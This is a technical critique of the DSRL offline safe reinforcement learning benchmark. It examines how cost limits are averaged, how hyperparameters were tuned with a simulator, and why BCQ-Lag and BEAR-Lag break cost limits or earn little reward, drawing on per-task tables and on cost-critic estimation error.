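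DSRL tests only the final version of each policy. This prevents researchers from testing many versions and reporting the best one, but if a method's cost fluctuates during training, its score depends on when training stops. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) keeps the same rule and training lengths, which are 100,000 steps for the robot suites and 200,000 for MetaDrive.

Testing at several limits is better than testing at just one, because a method could do well at one limit by luck. But the main results table averages the results across the three limits, which can hide large differences between them. The table below shows three invented policies in a suite with limits of 10, 20 and 40.

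| Raw cost at each limit | Normalised cost at each limit | Average | Verdict | Limits broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17, 17, 17 | 1.7, 0.85, 0.425 | 0.99 | Safe | The tightest |
| 5, 10, 75 | 0.5, 0.5, 1.875 | 0.96 | Safe | The loosest |
| 25, 12, 12 | 2.5, 0.6, 0.3 | 1.13 | Unsafe | The tightest |

The first policy has a cost of 17 whatever limit it is given. This exceeds the tightest limit by 70%, but the policy still counts as safe. The third policy also exceeds only the tightest limit, yet it counts as unsafe.

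For a policy whose raw cost C is the same at every limit, the average is

(C/10 + C/20 + C/40) / 3 ≈ C / 17.1

A policy with the same cost under all three limits counts as safe if that cost is no more than about 17. In SafetyGymnasium, where the limits are twice as high, the figure is about 34. The tightest limit accounts for four sevenths of this policy's score, because the same cost is a larger fraction of a smaller limit. A score above 1 can therefore come mainly from the tightest limit, and a method can score below 1 without meeting all three.

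Averaging over a whole suite creates a similar problem. BC-All's average cost on the 21 SafetyGymnasium tasks is 3.03, but its median is 1.97, and it stays within the limit on six tasks. One task, HalfCheetahVelocity, has a cost of 13.1 and raises the average by about half a point. Counting the tasks on which a method stays within the limit avoids this distortion, although each task's cost is still an average over three limits.

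Later papers often use the DSRL datasets with a different protocol. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still averages over three limits and takes some baseline results from the DSRL implementation. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses one limit per suite, while *Certified Safety Curation* reports raw costs. Their results aren't directly comparable with the original scores, even for the same method on the same task.

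### Tuning with the simulator

Every method has settings to choose before training, such as the learning rate or the strength of the cost penalty. Liu and colleagues chose them in three steps.

1. They removed the cost limit and adjusted general settings, such as the learning rate and network size, until the agent could do the task.
2. They set the cost limit to 40 and tried combinations of safety settings, such as the penalty coefficient for the Lagrangian methods. They kept the combination with the best overall performance.
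3. They tuned settings that only one method has, such as the number of attention heads in CDT.

To find out which settings worked, they ran the resulting policies in the simulator. A company that had only driving logs could do this only by testing its candidate policies on the road. As *Beyond Hard Constraints* notes, the standard DSRL baselines do not assume access to a simulator during training, but the choice of settings relied on one.

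Liu and colleagues say they wanted to test the methods' maximum capabilities without bias, and that tuning without access to the environment is an open research problem outside the scope of their paper. Tuning with the simulator is reasonable for a benchmark meant to measure each method's best performance. It also makes poor results more informative, because a user with only a dataset has little reason to expect better from a method that exceeds the limit even with the simulator's help. Good results are harder to apply to that user's case, because the scores are probably better than the user would get.

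How much the benchmark scores overstate a method's performance depends on how closely the researchers fitted its settings to each task. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) warns that choosing the best settings separately for every dataset "can be overly optimistic", and uses the same settings for all the tasks in a domain. Liu and colleagues also reuse their main published settings across many tasks. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag, for example, use the same controller settings for the Lagrange multiplier in all three suites. Sharing settings leaves less room to exploit the simulator than tuning them separately for each of the 38 tasks.

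However, some methods might have scored better if the researchers had tuned them at a limit tighter than 40. That limit is the middle one in SafetyGymnasium but the loosest in BulletSafetyGym and MetaDrive. A penalty strong enough at 40 may be too weak at 10, and the tightest limit often has the most influence on the average. Liu and colleagues also don't explain how they weighed reward against cost when they judged "overall performance", so it is unclear whether the chosen settings favour caution or reward.

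The problem also occurs outside safe learning. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) argue that offline methods are hard to compare because researchers often tune them with extensive, undocumented online testing. They propose reporting performance as a function of the number of test episodes used for tuning. Their procedure trains policies with randomly chosen settings, then simulates a user who has a fixed number of episodes to find the best of eight policies. A method that does well after a few episodes is more practical than one that needs hundreds. Liu and colleagues document their tuning steps but don't report how many test episodes they used.

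Researchers have since made some progress on tuning from data alone. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents TOReL, a method that selects settings without running any policies. In its experiments, an online tuning algorithm needed substantial interaction to identify good settings reliably, and on the Walker2d robot it never matched TOReL within the budget tested. Those experiments measured reward, and tuning for a cost limit may be harder because a correct ranking of the candidates doesn't show which ones meet the limit.

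### The printed spreads

The journal version of the benchmark paper prints a standard deviation beside each average, and its caption says that this covers all 180 episodes. The figures do not seem to follow the same calculation throughout. On CarCircle1, BC-All has a cost of 4.39 ± 0.1. BC-All ignores the limit, so its raw cost should be about the same at all three limits. An average of 4.39 would correspond to a raw cost of about 150. Dividing by the three limits gives

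150/20 = 7.5,  150/40 ≈ 3.8,  150/80 ≈ 1.9

These three numbers have a standard deviation of about 2.3, even if every episode has the same raw cost. Differences between episodes could only increase it. BCQ-Lag's entry for the same task is 5.25 ± 2.76, and that spread is about what the different limits alone would produce for a policy with a constant raw cost.

The BC-All figure may measure only the variation between seeds, after averaging over limits, or Liu and colleagues may have scored BC-All against a single limit, since it doesn't need retraining for each one. *Certified Safety Curation* retrained BC-All and reported its raw costs, but they don't show which explanation is right. On PointCircle1 the raw cost was 156. Dividing by the limit gives 4.55 when averaged over the three limits and 3.90 for a limit of 40 alone. The benchmark's figure of 3.98 is closer to the single-limit result.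 On PointButton2 the same calculations give 1.94 and 1.66, and the benchmark's 2.02 is closer to the three-limit average.

The difference between the two calculations is small enough that it rarely changes whether BC-All counts as safe, but it matters more for claims about reliability. A method with a small printed standard deviation may be no more consistent than one with a large standard deviation, so readers can't use them to tell which methods are stable or whether a small difference between two averages is meaningful.

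## BCQ-Lag on the 38 tasks: costs close to those of plain imitation

The journal version of the benchmark paper, from July 2024, gives scores for all 38 DSRL tasks. In each of the three suites, BCQ-Lag's average cost was between two and just over three times the limit. BC-All, which imitates the whole dataset and ignores cost, had similar average costs.

| Suite | BCQ-Lag reward | BCQ-Lag cost | BC-All reward | BC-All cost |
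|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium (21 tasks) | 0.50 | 3.29 | 0.46 | 3.03 |
| BulletSafetyGym (8 tasks) | 0.74 | 3.11 | 0.64 | 3.36 |
| MetaDrive (9 tasks) | 0.54 | 2.05 | 0.42 | 2.06 |

BCQ-Lag earned more reward than BC-All in every suite, but its costs were nearly the same. One extreme task, HalfCheetahVelocity, accounts for most of the cost difference in SafetyGymnasium. Without that task, the suite's average costs are 2.55 for BCQ-Lag and 2.52 for BC-All.

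### How many tasks stay within the limit

Liu and colleagues print the scores but no totals. Going through their results task by task gives the following counts.

| Method | Cost at most 1 | Cost at most 1.1 | Cost above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 7 | 9 | 20 |
| BCQ-Lag | 8 | 9 | 20 |
| CDT | 21 | 24 | 2 |
| BC-Safe | 31 | 34 | 2 |

The first column uses the benchmark's own definition of a safe policy. Some scores are close to the limit (BCQ-Lag has a cost of 0.99 on PointPush2 and 1.02 on one of the driving tasks), so the second column allows an excess of 10%. With that allowance, BCQ-Lag and BC-All are safe on the same number of tasks. Each also has serious violations, with a cost of more than twice the limit, on 20 tasks. The scores are averages over three limits, so a method can exceed the tightest limit on a task that counts as safe.

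BCQ-Lag and BC-All also met the cost limit on mostly the same tasks. BCQ-Lag met it on eight tasks, and BC-All met it on six of those: PointGoal1, CarGoal1, PointPush1, PointPush2, CarPush1 and CarRun. On these six, a policy can meet the limit just by copying the data. The other two were Walker2dVelocity and easydense, a driving task with easy roads and dense traffic. BC-All met the limit on CarPush2 with a cost of 0.90, but BCQ-Lag exceeded it with 1.38.

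On 23 of the 30 tasks where BCQ-Lag exceeded the limit, BC-Safe stayed within it by imitating the safe trajectories in the same dataset, so the datasets do not explain most of the violations. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports an even better result for B2R, a sequence model related to CDT, which met the limit on 35 of the 38 tasks. Like BC-Safe, B2R discards the trajectories that exceed the limit, but it then relabels the rest as if each had started with the full cost allowance. With a limit of 10, for example, a trajectory that cost 4 has 6 added to its remaining-cost label at every step. The model therefore learns how to act under a target of 10 from all the safe trajectories, not just the few that cost almost exactly 10.

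Liu and colleagues fault BCQ-Lag and similar methods for both excessive caution and excessive risk, but BCQ-Lag's averages show mainly the risk. On all eight tasks where it met the cost limit, it earned at least as much reward as BC-Safe. On four of them (PointGoal1, CarGoal1, PointPush1 and PointPush2), it earned more than any other method that met the limit. In the 2023 preprint, Liu and colleagues single out its PointGoal1 result, a reward of 0.71 at a cost of 0.98, as impressive.

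BCQ-Lag came closest to over-conservatism on a driving task with medium roads and sparse traffic. It earned a reward of 0.44 there, about half of BC-All's 0.83, and its cost of 1.16 was still over the limit. CDT earned 0.87 at a slightly lower cost of 1.10.

### What the multiplier changed

BCQ-Lag and BC-All have similar average costs on MetaDrive because large differences on individual tasks largely offset each other. On easy roads with sparse traffic, BCQ-Lag's cost was 5.01 and BC-All's was 1.54. On medium roads with sparse traffic, BCQ-Lag's cost was 1.16 and BC-All's was 3.34.

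The table below compares BCQ-Lag with BC-All on each of the 38 tasks.

| BCQ-Lag's reward, compared with BC-All | Lower cost | Higher cost |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 5 tasks | 23 tasks |
| Equal | 3 tasks | 0 tasks |
| Lower | 5 tasks | 2 tasks |

On most tasks, then, BCQ-Lag earned more reward than BC-All and incurred more cost. If copying the data leaves part of the cost allowance unused, a good constrained method should use some of it to earn more reward. On CarGoal1, BCQ-Lag's reward was 0.47, compared with 0.39 for BC-All, and its cost was 0.78, compared with 0.33, which is still within the limit. BCQ-Lag stayed within the limit on five of these 23 tasks and exceeded it on the other 18. On DroneRun, for example, its reward was 0.72, compared with 0.24 for BC-All, but its cost was 5.54, compared with 2.13.

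On this measure, BCQ-Lag broke the limit about as often as BC-All, which has no constraint. This doesn't prove that the multiplier had no effect, because BC-All differs from BCQ-Lag in more than the multiplier. The proper comparison would be with plain BCQ, which maximises reward and might well have incurred higher costs than imitation. The multiplier may have removed some of that extra cost. Liu and colleagues trained their methods without a cost limit in the first step of tuning, but they don't publish the resulting costs.

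BC-All's scores are also uncertain, especially on the velocity tasks. Walker2dVelocity looks like BCQ-Lag's clearest success, since it matched BC-All's reward of 0.79 and cut the cost from 3.88 to 0.17. But when *Certified Safety Curation* retrained BC-All on that task, the raw cost was only 10. Averaged over DSRL's three limits, this is

(10/20 + 10/40 + 10/80) / 3 ≈ 0.29

so that copy was safe as well. Part of BCQ-Lag's apparent success may be due to an unusually bad BC-All result in the original benchmark.

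The retrained copies cover 15 of the tasks, with one training run and 100 test episodes for each. Converting all the costs in the same way gives a rough check on the wider comparison. BCQ-Lag's cost is higher than the retrained copy's on 10 of the 15 tasks, and higher than the original BC-All's on 11. Results on individual tasks change, but BCQ-Lag does not look safer overall.

### HalfCheetahVelocity

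BCQ-Lag did worst on HalfCheetahVelocity, where the two-legged robot has to run under a speed limit.

| Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag | 1.05 | 18.21 |
| CDT | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| BC-All | 0.97 | 13.10 |
| BC-Safe | 0.88 | 0.54 |

BCQ-Lag earned 5% more reward than CDT and incurred about 1,800 times the cost. A Lagrangian method is supposed to reject that trade. With λ as the price per unit of normalised cost, and leaving out the constant term, the two policies are worth

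BCQ-Lag: 1.05 − 18.21λ

CDT: 1.00 − 0.01λ

The CDT and BCQ-Lag policies have equal value at λ = 0.05 / 18.20, or about 0.003, and CDT's is better at any higher λ. At λ = 0.1, for example, CDT's policy has a value of about 1.00 and BCQ-Lag's has a value of −0.77. BC-Safe's policy has a lower reward, but it also beats BCQ-Lag's when λ is above about 0.01.

With accurate cost estimates, the multiplier should soon have risen past such a low value. These values are in the benchmark's normalised units, but the λ in the code multiplies a critic's estimate on a different scale, so 0.003 can't be used directly as a setting for λ. It only shows how little reward a safe policy would have had to give up.

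BCQ-Lag's policy was also more extreme than anything in its dataset. The highest cost of any recorded trajectory on this task is 250. A policy that cost 250 under all three limits would have an average normalised cost of

(250/20 + 250/40 + 250/80) / 3 ≈ 7.3

BCQ-Lag's 18.21 is far above this, so its raw cost must have exceeded 250 under at least one limit. If the raw cost was the same under all three limits, it was about 620 per episode. Its reward of 1.05 is also higher than that of any recorded trajectory. Copying reckless trajectories would not normally produce a faster, higher-cost policy than all of them. More likely, BCQ-Lag's adjustments to the recorded actions pushed the robot towards higher speed, and the cost penalty was too weak to prevent this. Underestimating the cost would weaken the penalty in this way.

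BC-All's score of 13.10 is harder to explain, since BC-All doesn't try to increase reward. Small copying errors may have carried the robot into unfamiliar states. The BC-All policy retrained for *Certified Safety Curation* had a raw cost of 106, or about 3.1 on the same scale. Comparing BCQ-Lag with CDT is therefore more informative on this task than comparing it with BC-All.

Even the comparison with CDT uses averages over three limits. CDT's average cost is 0.01, and costs cannot be negative, so its cost was at most about 0.03 at any limit. BCQ-Lag's average does not show how its cost varied between limits, and the penalty on cost at which the two methods break even could differ at each.

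*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* gives scores for a single cost limit of 10. BCQ-Lag has a reward of 1.04 and a cost of 57.06, and CDT has 0.97 and 0.55. The break-even penalty per unit of cost is even lower here, at about 0.001. However, the spread reported for BCQ-Lag's cost, 8.29, is identical to the one in the DSRL results, and the same is true on other tasks. At least some of these figures were probably taken from earlier work, so they are weak independent confirmation.

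### The Circle tasks

Liu and colleagues remark that many methods break the limit on SafetyGymnasium's Circle tasks, while the same methods can stay safe on BulletSafetyGym's, although the tasks are almost identical. In both suites, the robot earns reward for circling and incurs cost for leaving a permitted area. Safety-Gymnasium's *Circle*, the documentation page for its version, gives the reward at each step as

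reward = (speed around the centre) / (1 + distance from the circle's edge)

The robot therefore earns most by moving fast along the edge. Level 1 has two boundary walls and level 2 has four.

| Task | Steps per episode | BCQ-Lag cost | BC-All cost | BC-Safe cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium PointCircle1 | 500 | 2.38 | 3.98 | 0.16 |
| SafetyGymnasium PointCircle2 | 500 | 2.60 | 4.17 | 0.99 |
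| SafetyGymnasium CarCircle1 | 500 | 5.25 | 4.39 | 1.38 |
| SafetyGymnasium CarCircle2 | 500 | 6.58 | 6.44 | 3.38 |
| BulletSafetyGym BallCircle | 200 | 2.36 | 4.71 | 0.65 |
| BulletSafetyGym CarCircle | 300 | 1.89 | 3.74 | 0.84 |
| BulletSafetyGym DroneCircle | 300 | 3.07 | 3.03 | 0.57 |
| BulletSafetyGym AntCircle | 500 | 2.87 | 4.90 | 0.96 |

The remark is accurate for BC-Safe, which met the limit on two of the four SafetyGymnasium tasks and all four BulletSafetyGym tasks. It also fits CPQ, which met the limit on one task in SafetyGymnasium and three in BulletSafetyGym. BCQ-Lag also did better in BulletSafetyGym, where its cost on CarCircle was 1.89, compared with 5.25 on SafetyGymnasium's CarCircle1, but it exceeded the limit on all eight tasks.

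Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to SafetyGymnasium's episodes, which are typically longer and cover less simulated time per step. They suggest that shorter episodes could make training easier.

The length of a time step might affect a cost critic in three ways. Suppose a car will leave the permitted area in two seconds. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, the violation is 20 steps away, and with γ = 0.99 a cost of 1 counts as 0.82 in the current estimate. If each step lasts a fiftieth of a second, the violation is 100 steps away and counts as only 0.37. Information about the violation also has to pass back through five times as many steps, and errors can build up on the way. A single short action also barely changes the car's path, so the critic has to distinguish between actions with almost the same future cost.

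But Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing only the episode length or the time step, and their results fit it only partly. AntCircle has 500 steps, as many as the SafetyGymnasium tasks, yet BCQ-Lag's cost was far lower there than on either of SafetyGymnasium's car tasks. Within SafetyGymnasium, where the number of steps is the same, the point robot's cost was less than half the car's at both levels. The type of robot seems to matter at least as much as episode length.

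The limits don't explain the car's improvement either. They allow an average cost per step of 0.04 to 0.16 on CarCircle1 and about 0.03 to 0.13 on BulletSafetyGym's CarCircle, so they are slightly stricter on the second task. That task's recorded trajectories are less extreme, with a highest cost of 100 in 300 steps, compared with 250 in 500 on CarCircle1. This could make imitation safer, but BC-All's cost fell by only 15% between the two tasks, while BCQ-Lag's fell by 64%.

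The Circle tasks provide some of the best evidence in the benchmark that the penalty on cost has an effect. On five of the eight, BCQ-Lag's cost was between 38% and 50% lower than BC-All's, and on four of those five, its reward was no more than 0.05 below BC-All's. But its lowest cost on any Circle task was 89% over the limit.

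## BEAR-Lag: within the limit mostly when it earns almost nothing

BEAR-Lag met the cost limit on 14 of the 38 DSRL tasks, six more than BCQ-Lag. On eleven of those 14, however, its normalised reward was 0.15 or less. Liu and colleagues report these averages:

| Suite | BEAR-Lag reward | BEAR-Lag cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | 0.39 | 2.70 | 4 of 21 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 0.48 | 3.80 | 1 of 8 |
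| MetaDrive | 0.02 | 0.39 | 9 of 9 |

BEAR-Lag usually broke the limit on the robot tasks, and its cost was more than twice the limit on 19 of the 29. It never broke the limit on the driving tasks, but it earned almost no reward there.

### The fourteen tasks

Three of the 14 tasks are PointPush1, PointPush2 and CarPush1, where BC-All, which imitates the whole dataset, also met the limit. BEAR-Lag's reward on these was within 0.03 of BC-All's, so it gained little over imitation. BC-All met the limit on four more tasks, and BEAR-Lag broke it on all four. The worst violation was on CarRun, where BEAR-Lag had a reward of 0.68 and a cost of 7.78, compared with 0.97 and 0.33 for BC-All.

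The other eleven are the nine driving tasks, AntRun and AntVelocity. BC-All broke the limit on all of them, so BEAR-Lag did lower the cost, but its highest reward was only 0.15, on AntRun. Wherever copying the data broke the limit, BEAR-Lag either broke it too or earned almost no reward.

The pattern is similar across all 38 tasks. BEAR-Lag had a lower cost than BC-All on 21 of them, but on 16 of those 21 it also had a lower reward.

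### The same data allowed more reward

Other methods earned far more reward from the same datasets without breaking the limit, so the data don't explain BEAR-Lag's low reward. On AntVelocity, where a four-legged robot runs under a speed limit, BEAR-Lag had a reward of −1.01 and a cost of zero. CDT, the sequence model, had a reward of 0.98 and a cost of 0.39, and BC-Safe did about as well. On AntRun, CDT had a reward of 0.72 and a cost of 0.91.

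On the driving tasks, CDT averaged a reward of 0.42 at a cost of 0.80, and BC-Safe averaged 0.18 at 0.58. Both averages include tasks where the method exceeded the cost limit, so it is fairer to compare results on individual tasks.

| Roads and traffic | BEAR-Lag reward | BEAR-Lag cost | CDT reward | CDT cost | BC-Safe reward | BC-Safe cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, sparse | 0.11 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
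| Easy, average | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Easy, dense | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Medium, sparse | −0.03 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 1.10 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Medium, average | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Medium, dense | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 2.41 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Hard, sparse | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 3.25 |
| Hard, average | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
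| Hard, dense | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

On all nine driving tasks, CDT or BC-Safe earned more reward than BEAR-Lag while meeting the limit. Their best safe reward on each task ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, so even a good safe driver scores well below 1 on these tasks. BEAR-Lag came closest on easy roads with sparse traffic, where it matched BC-Safe's reward of 0.11 but had about four times the constraint cost.

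### Too cautious, or unable to do the task?

A method is usually called over-conservative when it stays under the cost limit but gives up reward that a safe policy could have earned. BEAR-Lag's eleven low-reward results fit that definition, but the definition doesn't identify the cause. The cost penalty may be holding back a policy that could otherwise perform well, or the policy may never have learned the task. Weakening the penalty would help only in the first case.

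The driving results look more like failed learning than caution. A policy that gives up reward for safety should at least have a low cost compared with other methods. But on six of the nine tasks, CDT or BC-Safe had both a higher reward and a lower cost than BEAR-Lag. With medium roads and average traffic, for example, BC-Safe earned 0.31 at a cost of 0.21, while BEAR-Lag earned nothing at a cost of 0.34. This isn't conclusive, because a policy trained with a bad cost critic might give up reward to avoid the wrong things.

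AntVelocity's score is odd in another way. A normalised reward of 0 corresponds to the lowest reward recorded for the task, so −1.01 is below it by slightly more than the whole recorded range. Suppose the recorded rewards ran from 1,500 to 3,000. A score of −1.01 would then mean a reward of about −15:

1,500 − 1.01 × (3,000 − 1,500) = −15

A robot that only walked too slowly would probably score closer to the recorded runs. CPQ has exactly the same result in the benchmark, −1.01 at zero cost, and Chemingui and colleagues report it for a third method, CCAC, under a different cost limit. The three policies more likely share a useless behaviour, such as falling over at the start, than the same degree of caution. A robot on the ground can't exceed a speed limit, so its zero cost is weak evidence that the method learned the constraint.

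On some tasks BEAR-Lag failed at both reward and cost, which caution can't explain. On BallRun its reward was −0.47 and its cost 5.03. On CarRun it also left the range of the data altogether. The most costly CarRun trajectory in the dataset has a cost of 40, and a policy that always cost 40 would have an average normalised cost of

(40/10 + 40/20 + 40/40) / 3 ≈ 2.33

BEAR-Lag's 7.78 is more than three times as high, although BEAR is designed to keep the policy near recorded behaviour. So BEAR-Lag sometimes fails to learn a task for reasons other than an excessive cost penalty, and some of its low-cost results may be failures of this kind in which the cost was low by chance.

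Too little training is one possible reason. Kim and colleagues retrained BEAR-Lag on all 38 tasks for a million updates, at least five times as many as in the original benchmark. The driving average hardly moved, with a reward of 0.01 and a cost of 0.14. AntVelocity improved to 0.32 at a cost of 0.12, so the original score was not inevitable, but three other velocity tasks went the opposite way:

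| Task | Reward, Liu and colleagues | Cost, Liu and colleagues | Reward, Kim and colleagues | Cost, Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopperVelocity | 0.34 | 5.86 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 0.98 | 6.58 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Walker2dVelocity | 0.86 | 3.10 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Across the whole retest, BEAR-Lag met the limit on 19 tasks, and its reward was below 0.1 on 14 of them. The length of training may not explain the change in the velocity results, because Kim and colleagues also used their own code and a different rule for choosing which policies to report. But the robots in the velocity tasks could clearly run in the first experiment. A robot that runs too fast in one experiment and barely moves in the other is better evidence of an overpowering constraint than a car that never drives in either.

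### Experiments that would separate the two

The most useful control would be BEAR trained on the same data without the cost constraint. If plain BEAR earned a driving reward of 0.5 and BEAR-Lag earned 0.02, the constraint would be responsible for the loss. If plain BEAR also earned 0.02, the constraint would not explain BEAR-Lag's low reward.

Liu and colleagues did something close to this in the first step of their tuning, when they trained the base methods without a cost limit. They report that "most" of the methods could do the task after a few trials, but they don't say which ones failed or on which tasks, so we can't tell whether BEAR learned to drive.

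In *VOCE*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained BEAR and three other reward-only methods on the Point-Button navigation task, using data from a safe expert. They report that such methods earned high rewards but could not guarantee safety. The high rewards show that BEAR can learn at least one task of this type from suitable data. The experiment does not explain the driving results, though, because BEAR-Lag broke the limit on DSRL's two PointButton tasks instead of being too cautious.

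Chemingui and colleagues ran the right sort of control, though with a different base method. They trained TD3+BC, which combines a standard reward-maximising method with imitation, on DroneCircle while holding λ fixed at each of five values between 0 and 5. They also ran their own method, which chooses among such values during training. These are some of their results for a cost limit of 40:

| Multiplier | Reward | Cost |
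|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0.90 | 2.27 |
| Chosen during training | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| λ = 5 | 0.42 | 0.00 |

The run with λ = 0 shows that TD3+BC can learn the task, and the run with adaptive λ shows that a safe policy can earn a reward of at least 0.65. The policy trained with λ = 5 earned only 0.42 and used none of its cost allowance, which is hard to explain except as over-conservatism. Even with this heavy penalty, it earned far more than BEAR-Lag did on any driving task.

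Scores at each limit would also help, because an over-cautious policy should usually earn more as the limit loosens, while a policy that never learned the task should earn about the same. The final value of λ would be useful as well, since a value of zero would mean the cost penalty was off and could not have been holding the reward down at the end of training. Liu and colleagues report neither, only averages over the three limits.

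### The explanation by cost-critic error

Liu and colleagues blame both the risky and the cautious failures on the cost-critic errors described earlier. Suppose the limit and the policy's true cost are both 20. λ then falls if the critic predicts 15 and rises if it predicts 25.

How far the true cost ends up from the limit depends on whether the critic's prediction changes with the policy's behaviour. If the critic is always 5 too low, the policy takes more risks as λ falls, until its true cost reaches 25. The prediction is then at the limit of 20, so λ stops falling, and the normalised cost is 1.25. If the critic is always 5 too high, training settles at a true cost of 15, or 0.75 after normalisation. Both errors are worth correcting, but neither produces results much like BEAR-Lag's.

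The outcome is worse if the critic keeps predicting 25 whatever the policy does. With a step size of 0.01, λ then rises by 0.05 at every update and reaches 50 after 1,000 updates, when the policy's objective consists almost entirely of the cost penalty. If the prediction is stuck at 15 instead, λ stays at zero while the policy's true cost climbs, and only the distance limit restrains the policy.

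BEAR-Lag's average costs would require large errors in the critic's predictions. In BulletSafetyGym its cost was 3.80 times the limit, or 76 for a limit of 20. For λ to have stayed at zero or levelled off, the critic must have predicted 20 or less, about a quarter of the true cost at most. Otherwise, λ was still rising when training stopped. On the driving tasks the cost was 0.39 times the limit, or 7.8 for a limit of 20. For λ to keep rising there, the critic must have predicted more than two and a half times the true cost.

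An overestimate of that size would explain the low driving cost, but not by itself the missing reward. BC-Safe's policies met the limit on eight of the nine tasks, with an average cost of 0.24 and an average reward of about 0.18. A policy aiming for an unnecessarily strict limit could have produced similar results. To explain a reward near zero, the critic's error must be bad enough to outweigh the reward or misdirect the policy, not just make the limit stricter.

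BCQ-Lag used the same driving data and multiplier-controller settings as BEAR-Lag, yet its average cost was about twice the limit. If cost-critic error explains both results, the errors must have gone in opposite directions on the same data. That is possible, since each method trains its critic on actions from its own policy. But the difference could also come from the base methods, for example if BEAR never learned to drive or if its second multiplier, α, outweighed the reward.

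Liu and colleagues could have tested their explanation by comparing each critic's prediction with the cost measured in the test episodes. They don't report that comparison, so the explanation is plausible but untested in their experiments.

### Later evidence on cost estimates

Later papers give a reason to expect cost critics to predict too little. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) describes the problem for offline learning. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 20, and the critic predicts 15 or 25 for each with equal probability. Its predictions are right on average. But a policy that tries to reduce cost picks the action with the lower prediction, and the average of the lower prediction is

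¾ × 15 + ¼ × 25 = 17.5

With four such actions, the average falls to about 15.6. Choosing the minimum turns harmless noise into an underestimate, which the critic then uses as a training target for earlier steps.

*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared predicted with true cost for SAC-Lag, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to the standard method SAC. The critic severely underestimated cost, and the policy met the constraint poorly. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) also traces violations to underestimated cost in high-cost regions. Both papers study agents that can collect new data, and a fixed dataset would probably make the bias harder to correct. Their results support the explanation for risky policies, but not the one for overly cautious policies, which requires the critic to overestimate cost.

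Guan and colleagues come closer to an offline test. Their method, VOCE, deliberately raises the cost critic's predictions for unfamiliar actions. When they removed this feature, rewards stayed about the same or rose, but the cost went over the limit on some of their four navigation tasks. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed the cost estimate and the policy's safety changed with it. However, they used their own method and datasets, and they didn't raise the predictions further to see whether the policy would become too cautious.

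Kim and colleagues measured estimation error on fixed data, but for reward rather than cost. They found that a recent group of methods related to COptiDICE could not estimate a policy's returns properly, and they added a correction. The correction cut the error by 70% to 92% on three simulated robots. The constrained version of their method, CORSDICE, met the limit on all 38 DSRL tasks, with an average driving reward of 0.62. Better estimation probably contributed to this, although CORSDICE differs from BEAR-Lag in many other ways. None of these experiments measured the error of BEAR-Lag's own cost critic.

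A cost estimate can also be wrong in *either* direction because of discounting. Liu, Li and Zhang (2025), in *C2IQL*, identify inaccurate discounted approximations of the constraint as an obstacle to better performance. Take an episode of 1,000 steps with a total cost of 20 and γ = 0.99. The discounted cost, measured from the start, depends on when the violations happen:

| When the 20 units of cost occur | Discounted cost |
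|---|---|
| In the first 20 steps | 18.2 |
| Evenly over the episode | 2.0 |
| In the last 20 steps | 0.001 |

If an algorithm converts the limit of 20 into a discounted limit of 2.0 by assuming an even spread, early violations count nine times too heavily and late ones count for almost nothing. This happens even with a perfect critic. BEAR-Lag averages its predictions over states from all parts of the recorded episodes, which reduces the effect of timing but makes the estimate depend on which states the old policies visited. C2IQL instead trains a model to reconstruct the undiscounted total from discounted values, so that it can compare that total with the undiscounted limit.

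## How the make-up of the data changes the outcome

BCQ-Lag's costs on DSRL were close to those of plain imitation, so changing the dataset should change its costs. Liu and colleagues wrote filters that thin a dataset, delete part of it or corrupt it, and trained the methods on the altered versions in three experiments. They give the results only as plots of scores averaged over each of the two robot suites. The plots show whether costs rose or fell, but they don't give exact figures for BCQ-Lag or BEAR-Lag.

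### Fewer trajectories

The density filter keeps a chosen percentage of a dataset's trajectories. Most methods' costs fell as that percentage rose. Liu and colleagues single out BCQ-Lag and CPQ as noticeably sensitive to the amount of data, while CDT, the sequence model, handled sparse data well.

If the filter thins every kind of behaviour evenly, the mixture of safe and unsafe driving stays the same, and a policy that copied the data perfectly would have the same cost at every dataset size. The sensitivity to size then most likely comes from worse cost estimates. Suppose a manoeuvre leads to a violation 30% of the time. With only two attempts in the dataset, there is a 49% chance that neither led to a violation, so the manoeuvre appears safe. With 20 attempts, the chance of seeing no violations is below 0.1%. Such underestimates make the policy more likely to choose risky manoeuvres.

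Lee and colleagues generated 10,000 random constrained problems, each small enough to solve exactly, with a cost limit of 0.1, and gave each method between 10 and 2,000 trajectories. One baseline estimated the transition probabilities from the data and then found the best policy for the estimated problem. With very few trajectories, this policy exceeded the cost limit by a wide margin, even though the policy that collected the data had stayed within it, and it earned no more reward. Because the solver was exact, the violations came from errors in the estimated probabilities.

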